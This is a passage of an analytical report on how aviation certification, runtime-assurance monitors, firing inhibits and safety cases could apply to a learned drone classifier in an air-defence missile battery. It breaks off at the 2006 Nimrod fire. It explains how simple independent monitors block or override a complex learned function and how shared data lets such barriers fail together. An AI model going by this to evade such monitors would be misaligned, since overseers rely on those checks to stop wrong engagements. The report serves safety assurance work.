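An engineer can require a drone classifier to label crop-sprayers as harmless, but no one can write the detailed requirements that specify which patterns of pixels make up a crop-sprayer. Training examples take their place. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that this breaks the link between levels of requirements. Engineers can check that the code carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but they cannot trace the network's thousands of weights back to the aircraft's requirements.

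Coverage also loses its value for neural networks, because one test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The code that runs a network is short. For each artificial neuron, it adds up the weighted inputs and, as in the ACAS Xu networks, outputs zero if the sum is negative. A single picture of a crop-sprayer runs every line. Some sums will probably be negative and others positive, so the same picture also tests both outcomes of the check for a negative sum. Because that check has only one condition, the picture also achieves modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest coverage requirement in aviation, without showing whether the network can recognise a drone.

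Engineers also find it hard to list the ways a network might fail, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance. The FAA and NASA have been exploring a different basis for approval, the Overarching Properties. Under this approach, developers argue that the system's specified behaviour is what people need (intent), that the system behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Patriot's overly broad missile criteria would fail on intent, and the mistyped OR would fail on correctness. A classifier that had learned to treat snow on the ground as a sign of a drone would fail on innocuity, the property the FAA considers the largest challenge for AI.

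### What Europe would require of data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance before it approves many applications. EASA (2026) classifies AI by the role people play, with AI assisting a person at Level 1, acting automatically under human oversight at Level 2, and operating with little or no human intervention in real time at Level 3. The battery at the example base would resemble Level 2 against a single drone and Level 3 against a missile that leaves no time for a veto.

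EASA's guidance adds "learning assurance" to the usual process, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the way a network learns and to show that it performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. Developers begin by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network itself is meant to operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain also guides which data they select and collect. The data must be complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the domain, and developers must record how they produced each version of the network from its data.

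The amount of data needed for completeness grows quickly. Suppose the domain at the example base has five height bands, six kinds of weather, four backgrounds and ten types of aircraft, which makes 1,200 combinations. A collection the size of CST Anti-UAV, with about 238,000 frames, would provide about 200 frames per combination if the frames were spread evenly. Even if those frames were independent and the classifier got them all right, they would support only a claim that its error rate is at most 1.5% in each combination. Real collections are never that even, and sleet at night is much harder to film than a clear afternoon.

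One of EASA's objectives requires developers to show that a trained network performs as well after it is converted to run on the equipment in service. Rounding the weights to save memory, for example, could turn a score of 0.503 into 0.498, which changes the decision if the threshold is 0.5. The Patriot failure at Dhahran began with a similarly small rounding error.

Developers must also give quantified limits on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on the data they used to build it. One mathematical approach relies on the size of the network. If training chooses one network out of M possible ones, using n independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ:

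true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million 8-bit weights has M = 2^8,000,000 possible forms, so ln M is about 5.5 million. With 238,000 training images and 95% confidence, the margin is √(5.5 million / 476,000), or about 3.4. This guarantees only that the error rate is below 340%, which is useless. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would require about 28 billion images. Researchers have found tighter limits for some networks, but testing on separate data is usually much more informative. If the classifier mislabels ten of 10,000 independent test images of harmless aircraft, the testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.17%. At the example base, that would allow up to 17 false declarations a year, compared with ten at the error rate seen in the test.

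Both calculations assume that the images are a random sample of what the classifier will encounter. Collecting such a sample is a reasonable goal for a camera that looks for runways, because airports do not disguise them. The assumption fails when an enemy chooses what the classifier sees.

### The American approach and the joint standard

The FAA starts with individual applications and plans to write general guidance from what it learns. Its roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The roadmap gives priority to learned AI and treats learning AI as a subject for research. Developers may collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance.

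The best-documented case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that it met the rules. Cofer works for Collins, and his co-authors work for two helicopter manufacturers, so all three have an interest in making approval easier. The network was rated level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. It also replaces a slower algorithm that engineers can use to find the right answer for any input, but nobody has such an algorithm for telling an air ambulance from a drone.

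SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a machine learning standard that American and European regulators could both accept. The committee's statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), set out what the standard would need. The draft, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, adds a stage for data, training and testing between system-level work and the existing software and hardware standards, which it leaves unchanged.

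SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee briefing, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. The committee missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. The other efforts are also unfinished:

| Work | Status in October 2026 | Main limits |
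|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 only |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, but is not final |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published for comment in November 2025 | Generic; a second proposal is to adapt them to each area of aviation |
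| FAA roadmap | First version, July 2024; no date set for formal advisory circulars | Low-risk uses first; continued learning in service left to research |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Level C at most; supervised learning that stays fixed in service |

EASA describes Issue 2 as a usable set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) calls the next issue the last concept paper in its current plan. The proposed rules respond to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the present level of safety. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026.

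The limit at level C would rule out most target classifiers. Shooting down an airliner is catastrophic, so a classifier whose labels lead directly to automatic fire would need level A unless an independent barrier justified a lower one. Like the joint committee, EASA does not currently accept machine learning in items at level A or B. It also will not lower a network's level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

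The amount of testing required probably explains part of this caution. A simulator could provide the 300,000 or so failure-free hours that the level C limit requires, but level A requires 10,000 times as many. For handwritten code, engineers make up for the missing hours with traceability and coverage checks, but these don't work on a neural network. The FAA's roadmap suggested in 2024 that agreed methods for high-risk learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government research report (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

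EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late for the European rules, and the FAA objects that it concentrates on how developers build a network instead of evaluating the finished one. The FAA wants developers to state the network's expected error, how confident they are in that figure, how much small changes in the input affect the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Military testers could use those measurements even when a supplier reveals little about its training process. But a good process may prevent errors that the test data would not expose, so a weapons programme has reason to ask for evidence about the process as well.

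The draft also excludes information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately. These exclusions matter even more for weapons, because an enemy will attack a battery's data and software, and the battery's safety depends partly on a supervisor with a few seconds to decide. A developer could follow the standard completely without addressing either problem.

### What military airworthiness covers

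Civil authorities would not normally approve the battery. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for its new rules, lists 17 sets of regulations to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling, all of them civil. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

Armed forces approve their own aircraft. American programmes use MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of airworthiness criteria with suggested ways of meeting each one. It treats airworthiness as the ability of an aircraft to take off, fly and land safely within its approved limits. The criteria cover many areas, including structures, engines, flight controls and software. They cover weapons mainly as a hazard to the aircraft carrying them. For example, a released bomb must clear the wing, gases from a gun must not stall the engine, and interlocks must prevent accidental firing.

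The NATO agreement STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other aircraft. Its first edition, from 2009, does not cover carrying or releasing weapons. It also does not cover flight that the drone's crew cannot predict, which many kinds of autonomy would involve.

Airworthiness engineers assessing a jet drone that escorts a fighter would examine its flight-control software very strictly, because an error could crash the aircraft into a town. They would also check whether its target classifier could interfere with the flight controls. If the classifier runs on a separate computer and only displays labels, they could reasonably give it a low assurance level, because labelling an airliner as hostile would not affect how safely the drone flies. An airworthiness certificate would therefore be good evidence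 that the drone can fly safely over houses, but no evidence that it chooses the right targets.

These codes are even less useful for a missile battery on the ground, because most of it never flies. Its classifier would have to pass the separate system-safety and weapons reviews. Reviewers could use aviation's methods, but they would need to apply them to the whole path from radar echo to launch.

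### What transfers to weapons

The written firing rule is the easiest part to assure in this way because it has few inputs, it changes slowly, and engineers can state exactly what it should do. They could apply level A methods to the rule, the launcher lock and the code that carries an operator's veto, probably at a small cost compared with that of the whole battery. This would give commanders good reason to believe that a locked battery will stay locked, but it would not improve the labels.

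A weapons programme can also adapt aviation's rules for data. It can define the conditions its classifier must handle, check the version that runs in the field, and record enough to investigate a mistake. EASA's second concept paper includes airport drone detectors and bird radars among its examples, and their sensors and networks could closely resemble the battery's. But the programme would need to rate the severity of errors again instead of relying on an approval given for airport use, because a false declaration at the base may launch an interceptor rather than delay flights.

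EASA's 2026 paper also warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions. At the example base, the question would be whether an operator can judge ten drones with 3 seconds for each.

Civil aviation nevertheless relies on cooperation that a battery cannot expect. Airliners file flight plans, answer radio calls and carry transponders, and collision-avoidance systems such as ACAS X depend heavily on transponder signals. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists civil uses of AI such as finding objects on runways and helping drones to avoid one another. Other people generally want these systems to succeed, whereas an enemy will imitate a friendly signal or send a type of drone that was not in the classifier's training data.

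The civil process also assumes that designs change slowly. If each new version of the classifier takes six months to approve and the enemy changes its drones every two months, the classifier will be three changes behind when it is approved. The joint committee has already worked on its standard for seven years, while the Pentagon's new drone group would have up to five years to spend its money. Waiting for the standard and then for a version that covers level A would leave bases undefended for years or, more likely, lead commanders to field weapons without a standard.

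Civil aviation has no close equivalent to this harm. An airline can keep an unapproved aircraft on the ground, where it harms nobody, but a base with its launchers locked remains open to attack. ARP4761A covers functions that stop working as well as functions that act wrongly, so engineers could use it to rate a missed drone as catastrophic too. But no interceptor could meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours, so engineers cannot simply apply the civil probability limits to the weapon.

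Aviation and military rules also assign responsibility differently. According to the FAA's roadmap, responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer as automation takes over a task. Military law and Directive 3000.09 still place duties on the commanders and operators who use an autonomous weapon. A commander who has never seen the classifier's test data may be responsible for a shot that depended on the classifier, so the unit needs the evidence in a form its officers can use.

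Assuring the slow-changing parts separately from the fast-changing ones would preserve much of aviation's rigour. Engineers could assure the lock and firing rule once, to level A, and retrain the classifier as new drones appear, with a shorter set of data checks each time. ARP4754B's option of pairing a level A function with a level C one is a precedent. This pairing works only for errors that the level A function can stop by itself. A lock on the landing corridor protects an airliner inside it whatever the classifier decides, but does not protect an air ambulance outside it.

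## Independent limits that can stop the system while it runs

The lock on the example base's landing corridor is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, separately verified monitor watches a complex function and blocks or replaces its output when the system is about to break a limit. The US Air Force already uses such monitors to stop fighters hitting the ground and to test learned software in flight. Runtime assurance is harder for weapons because a battery that holds its fire leaves the base exposed, whereas an aircraft can often escape danger by levelling its wings and climbing.

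### A simple monitor around a complex function

Many designs follow the Simplex architecture, which researchers first proposed as a safe way to test new controllers, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A complex controller runs the system in normal operation, and a much simpler one serves as a backup. A monitor checks whether the system would stay safe under the complex controller's next command. If it would not, a switch substitutes the simple controller's command.

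*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the American standards body ASTM, turns this idea into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. It adds an input manager that checks data before the monitor uses them. At the example base, the engagement software might propose firing at a track. The input manager would reject out-of-date or physically impossible positions. The monitor would compare the target's position and the interceptor's path with the landing corridor, and the switch would pass the order or replace it with "hold".

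Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the guarantee holds whatever the complex function does, so engineers need not repeat the proof each time that function changes. But they have to prove several things first:

- The monitor detects every approach to the limit that it claims to cover, early enough for the fallback to work.
- The switch obeys only the monitor and always passes on exactly one command.
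- The fallback is ready as soon as the monitor selects it, and keeps the system within its limits from any condition in which it might have to take over.

F3269 allows designers to rely on the arrangement only in conditions covered by both a monitor and a fallback. An interceptor that cannot receive orders in flight has no fallback once launched, so the protection ends at launch.

The monitor also has to keep working when the complex function fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that in the original Simplex design, a fault in a shared operating system can crash the safety controller or the switching logic. Engineers can avoid this by putting both on a separate chip, and *S3A* (2012) extends that approach to protect against malware in the complex controller. The corridor lock at the base would likewise need its own processor and a direct connection to the firing circuit.

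A simple monitor can enforce only simple limits. It can check a position, a time, a number of shots or a coded reply, but to block every shot at an air ambulance it would have to recognise the aircraft. It would then need its own classifier, which would be as hard to prove correct as the one it monitors. F3269 also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

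### How early the switch must act

The switch has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. Simplex switches at the edge of the recovery region, which *Certified Control* (2021) defines as the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. F3269 similarly sets a trigger threshold inside the actual limit, and requires designers to account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

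For an interceptor flying towards the landing corridor, the necessary margin is roughly:

margin = speed × (age of the data + reaction time) + distance needed to stop

Suppose the interceptor flies at 100 m/s, its reported position can be 2 seconds old, the monitor and radio link need 1 second to abort it, and the wreckage travels another 200 m. The monitor must then act 100 × (2 + 1) + 200 = 500 m before the edge of the corridor. With that margin on both sides, a corridor 2 km wide closes a strip 3 km wide to the interceptor. Fresher position data would allow a smaller margin, but reducing the margin without it could drop wreckage into the path of an airliner.

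### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots who black out or lose their bearings sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, the pilot is the complex function being monitored. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up. When that path comes too close to the ground on a stored terrain map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

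Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS's developers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To avoid doing harm, the system must not take over during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, it must not take over during landings, and the pilot can turn it off. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch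 it off.

Developers therefore needed to know when a pull-up counts as unnecessary. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to decide that Auto GCAS should wait until the aircraft was less than 1.5 seconds from the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. An aircraft descending at the average rate of the Arizona dive, at least 900 feet per second, falls about 1,350 feet in that time.

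The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Before the system entered service, a forecast published by DefenceTalk predicted that it would save 14 aircraft and ten people over the F-16's remaining life. The number of people saved has already passed that forecast. The Air Force has since put the system on the F-35, and the Navy will begin installing it on two of its own jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

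This is strong evidence that an automatic limit can save people when warnings have failed. But Auto GCAS has an easier task than a battery's monitor would, because terrain stays where the map shows it and is not disguised, and pulling up rarely harms anyone.

### Learned pilots inside fixed limits

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights with learned agents between December 2022 and September 2023. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the programme. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the agents progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose engagements with a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within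 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Covering 2,000 feet at that speed takes about 1.1 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to notice and correct a mistake.

The test school therefore relied on automatic limits as well as its safety pilots. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, "safety trips" that date from the 1990s monitor more than 200 limits on the X-62A. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trips disconnect the experimental software, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the trips kept the risk on every test flight no greater than in normal F-16 flying.

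The fixed limits also let the engineers work quickly. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Certifying each new agent to airliner standards would have made this pace impossible.

The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and knowing how often the automatic trips took over would be more useful. The officials also declined to say how often the agents won. The trips limited how the aircraft flew but could not check whether the aircraft in front was an enemy.

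Safety trips take control away abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual method on the X-62A. Their software mixes the pilot's command with that of a safe manoeuvre and gives the safe manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, height and position, and the software enforced them in all 14 test scenarios. At 95% confidence, 14 successes show only that it fails in no more than 19% of such scenarios. The method would also be of little use for a launch decision, because it works by mixing commands and an interceptor cannot be partly launched.

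Trials of AI pilots trained by machine learning have continued. In 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat. The agent advised the pilot aboard when to fire. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes a later X-62A project in which students at the test school helped develop an agent for evading missiles. Engineers trained that agent on billions of simulated missions in hours.

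### Limits for a defensive battery

A firing inhibit is a weapon's equivalent of a safety trip. It stops a launch when a condition is not met. Ship guns have long had mechanical cut-outs that stop them firing into the ship's own superstructure. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intend or, if they cannot, to end it or get further input from an operator. The next table lists inhibits that would suit the example base.

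| Limit | Wrong shot it stops | Wrong shot it lets through | Cost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fire sector | At a light aircraft on the landing path | At an air ambulance outside the sector | Drones in the sector go unopposed |
| Time and area limit | At a distant aircraft, or after the raid has ended | At a friendly aircraft nearby during the raid | A late drone gets through |
| Friendly-identification inhibit | At a helicopter that sends a valid reply but has a hostile label | At a jet with a failed transponder | An enemy may copy the reply |
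| Shot limit | Any after the permitted number | Any up to that number | A large raid uses up the allowance |
| Loss-of-link rule | At an aircraft the operator can no longer check | At an aircraft mislabelled while the link works | Jamming can silence the battery |

Each limit leaves gaps that another may cover. A friendly-identification inhibit would not have protected the RAF Tornado shot down in 2003, because the aircraft's transponder did not reply, but a no-fire sector over its route home could have. A shot limit cannot protect the first victim, but it can stop one fault from causing a series of deaths. A counter that cut power to the gun at Lohatla after ten rounds would have stopped the firing in just over half a second, unless the fault had also disabled the counter.

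Limits can also conflict. A jet that climbs to avoid the ground may hit another aircraft, so the US Air Force and its partners combined protection against both dangers in one system (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). At the base, aborting an interceptor to protect a helicopter might drop wreckage on the town. Designers need to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

### When holding fire is the dangerous choice

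The battery has no fallback that is safe for everyone, because holding fire protects friendly aircraft but endangers the people the battery defends. The earlier comparison of deaths assumed an automatic limit that never blocked a correct shot. Over 20 years, the good supervisor lets through 20 wrong shots and about 188 correct ones. A limit that stops nine in ten of the wrong shots prevents 18 of them, or 36 deaths if each would kill two people. But if it also blocks 19% of the correct shots, about 36 more drones get through. At one death per drone, the limit then saves no lives overall.

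If the landing corridor covers 10 degrees of the horizon, fewer than 3% of drones from random directions would approach along it, but an enemy with an airport chart could send all of them that way. The base could reduce this danger by lifting the lock when the control tower confirms that the corridor is empty, or by covering the corridor with jammers or a short-range gun.

Loss of the operator's link is harder to plan for. Suppose the link is down 1% of the time, at random. Over 20 years, the software would make about two correct and two false declarations during those periods. This table compares what the battery could do:

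| Behaviour while the link is down | Drones let through | Unintended engagements | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep firing, with a working inhibit that stops 90% of wrong shots | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Keep firing, with no working inhibit | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The better choice depends on whether the inhibit still works without the link. If the inhibit gets its data over the same link, the battery should hold fire, at least on these figures. But in a real attack, jamming could cut the link just as the drones arrived, and a battery that always held fire without the link could not shoot them down.

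Deciding who may override an inhibit is also harder for a battery than for a fighter. A pilot who turns off Auto GCAS mainly gives up his own protection, whereas a battery crew that overrides the corridor lock puts airline passengers at risk to protect itself. This is a reason to give control of the lock to a commander outside the crew, although a drone may arrive before the crew can reach the commander.

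### Two barriers that fail together

An inhibit adds the most protection when it catches the mistakes that the supervisor misses. For the two barriers together:

unintended engagements = false declarations × share the supervisor misses × share of those the inhibit also misses

A supervisor who misses 10% of the base's ten false declarations a year lets one through. If the inhibit also misses 10% and the two fail independently, 0.1 unintended engagements a year remain, which is exactly the target of one in ten years.

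Suppose the supervisor's screen and the inhibit use the same track data. When two tracks swap labels, a helicopter may appear on the screen as a drone, and the inhibit may check the drone's transponder record instead of the helicopter's. If the inhibit fails in half the cases that the supervisor misses, the number that get past both rises to 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, or ten over the battery's service life instead of two.

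Separate tests of the two barriers would not reveal the difference. This table shows what could happen to 1,000 false declarations in each case:

| | Supervisor catches, inhibit stops | Supervisor catches, inhibit fails | Supervisor misses, inhibit stops | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Shared track data | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In both rows, the supervisor and the inhibit each miss 100 false declarations, so each barrier succeeds 90% of the time. But with shared data, five times as many wrong shots get past both.

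Sharing data also makes false alarms harder to justify. An inhibit that relies on shared data prevents only ten unintended engagements in 20 years, compared with 18 for an independent one. It therefore stops saving lives overall once it blocks about 11% of correct shots, while an independent inhibit reaches that point at about 19%.

A second classifier would not necessarily help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant learned components remain vulnerable to related faults, and that using different algorithms or sensor types reduces the weaknesses they share. At the base, the inhibit could take aircraft positions from the civil air-traffic radar instead of the battery's own tracks. It would still share some weaknesses with the supervisor, since a hill could hide a helicopter from both radars.

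### Testing for independence

Engineers can begin by listing everything each barrier relies on, including radars, clocks, maps, power supplies and network links. A fault in anything on both lists could defeat both barriers. People belong on the lists too, since a technician who loads the wrong transponder codes may give both the supervisor and the inhibit false information.

Testers can then introduce faults with the launchers physically disabled. They might swap two track labels, move a track by 500 m, stop a clock or disconnect the equipment that queries transponders, and see whether the supervisor and the inhibit fail together. These tests cover only the faults the testers think to try.

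The inhibit also needs testing against software that behaves much worse than the real classifier. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly in formation within enforced limits. The plan also tests those limits separately, with a scripted controller in place of the network. At the base, testers could replace the classifier with a program that orders fire at every track. The no-fire sector should still block every shot into the corridor.

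Finally, testers need to count how often the inhibit fails on false declarations that real supervisors have missed. Under the zero-failure rule, five such cases without a failure would rule out a 50% failure rate at 95% confidence, and 29 would rule out a rate above 10%. A supervisor who misses one false declaration in ten would have to see about 290 false declarations to provide 29 cases, which would take 29 years of the base's own traffic. Testers would therefore have to create most of the cases by adding artificial tracks to ordinary watches, and those tracks must reproduce the faults that could mislead both barriers. If testers draw a false aircraft on the supervisor's screen but give the inhibit perfect data, the barriers will look independent even when they are not.

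## Safety cases, and standards from cars, industry and nuclear weapons

The example base can now collect counts of false declarations from shadow operation, catch rates from artificial tracks, and results from fault tests of the inhibit. None of these alone shows that the battery is acceptably safe. A safety case combines them into one written argument that people outside the project can check for flaws.

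The lock on the landing corridor shows the parts of such an argument. The claim is that the battery cannot fire into the corridor while the lock is on. The evidence is a test in which engineers replaced the classifier with a program that ordered fire at every track, and the lock blocked every shot into the corridor. The argument linking the two is that a lock that stops the worst possible software will also stop the real software. This assumes that the lock's map shows the corridor where aircraft actually fly. If the airport moves its approach path and nobody updates the map, the claim becomes false even though the test result is still true.

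Engineers in many industries draw these arguments as trees using Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A short case can also fit in a table.

### A short case for the example base

The top claim is that the battery will cause no more than one unintended engagement in ten years when used in its operator-supervised mode and within its stated conditions. The argument is that the software makes few false declarations, the supervisor stops most of them, and the inhibit stops most of the rest. The test results here are invented.

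| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels at most 1 in 1,000 harmless tracks as hostile | Ten false declarations among 9,990 harmless tracks in a year of shadow operation | Next year's traffic will resemble last year's |
| The supervisor stops nine in ten false declarations in time | Crews caught 261 of 290 artificial tracks during ordinary watches | Crews treat artificial tracks like real ones |
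| The inhibit stops nine in ten of those the supervisor misses | It blocked all 29 that the crews missed | The artificial tracks mislead both barriers as real faults would |
| The battery fires only in conditions that the other tests covered | Records of weather, traffic and software version, and a lock that engages outside those limits | The list includes every condition that matters |

The base meets its target if each sub-claim is exactly true, but the evidence does not quite establish that. At 95% confidence, the same results are consistent with 17 false declarations a year, a supervisor who misses 13% of them and an inhibit that misses 10% of those the supervisor misses. That gives 17 × 0.13 × 0.1 = 0.22 unintended engagements a year, about twice the target. All three barriers are unlikely to be that bad at once, but the base would need more tests, or barriers with some margin, to support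 the top claim with confidence.

The third sub-claim is the weakest, because all 29 cases are artificial and real faults may cause both barriers to fail together more often. The safety case also needs a separate claim about missed drones, since a battery with its launchers permanently locked would satisfy the current claim.

### What Britain requires

MIL-STD-882E relies mainly on a list of hazards, and officials accept the risk of each one separately. British rules put more weight on the overall argument that a system is safe. Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires contractors to produce a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

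Contractors must provide diverse evidence, so that an error in one test does not invalidate the whole safety argument. Their engineering work must also be able to find counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. If a launcher at the example base swung towards a flock of geese during a trial, the engineers would have to find out whether the design explains this behaviour or whether it counts against the safety case. Contractors must also record the assumptions and limits that matter to the system's operators in what the standard calls a command summary.

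The standard follows the British legal principle that employers should make risks to life as low as reasonably practicable. Meeting a numerical target may therefore not be enough. Suppose the base meets its target, but a £20,000 telephone line to the control tower would prevent a fifth of the remaining unintended engagements. Over 20 years the line would prevent 0.4 engagements, or 0.8 deaths if each kills two people. To refuse to install it, the ministry would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which would be difficult. The contractor can supply the figures, but only an accountable official may judge that the risk is low enough.

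The standard covers effectiveness and reliability only where they affect risk to life. A missed drone can kill people on the base, so a British safety case for the battery would probably have to cover missed engagements too.

The standard allows engineers who cannot trace a safety requirement into a learned component to give some other argument that the component meets the requirement. It does not set out what a good argument would contain.

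### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a method for building that argument in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces a section of the safety case. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they get a bad result.

In the first stage, engineers decide what the whole system needs from the learned component, allowing for the other barriers, including human supervisors, and for the automation bias that weakens those supervisors. If the supervisor and the inhibit at the example base each stop nine in ten errors, the classifier may mislabel about 1 in 1,000 harmless tracks. If the supervisor catches only 35%, like the students in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, the classifier may mislabel only about 1 in 6,500.

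The second stage turns this into requirements that testers can measure. "Do not endanger air ambulances" might become a limit on the share of air ambulances labelled hostile, which must hold in rain, at dusk and from every angle. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single score, because some errors are worse than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30. If two of the base's 10,000 yearly tracks were air ambulances, a classifier could label both hostile and still be 99.98% accurate.

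Third, developers specify how relevant, complete, balanced and accurate their data must be, and then check what they have collected. Most practical systems face too many combinations of conditions for the data to cover them all, so developers have to identify the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. Balance is easy to overlook. For example, 93.6% of the training data for one model that predicts kidney failure came from men. Labels can also be wrong. In one study of eye scans, a model's errors fell by 30% after specialists settled their disagreements over labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. At the base, somebody would likewise have to establish what each disputed track really was.

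In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate networks, choose one and record their reasons. For the base, for example, the record should show why they chose the middle threshold over the high one. In the fifth stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen network against every safety requirement, using data that the developers have never seen and that was collected to make the network fail. They may also use mathematical proof if the result matters in practice. A proof that the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 gives a commander very little information about how the network will perform in rain.

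In the sixth stage, engineers put the network into the complete system, test whether the original safety requirements still hold, and keep a log of erroneous behaviour.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly components that learn from labelled examples before entering service. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. If those requirements described an anti-radiation missile as broadly as Patriot's did in 2003, developers could follow all six stages and make a good argument that their network met the requirements, even though it would label a descending Tornado as a missile. The method also creates a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned component in a car's emergency braking system, reports that the process generates 34 items of evidence.

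### The safety case that missed a fire

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a hot-air duct at about 400 degrees. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished the year before.

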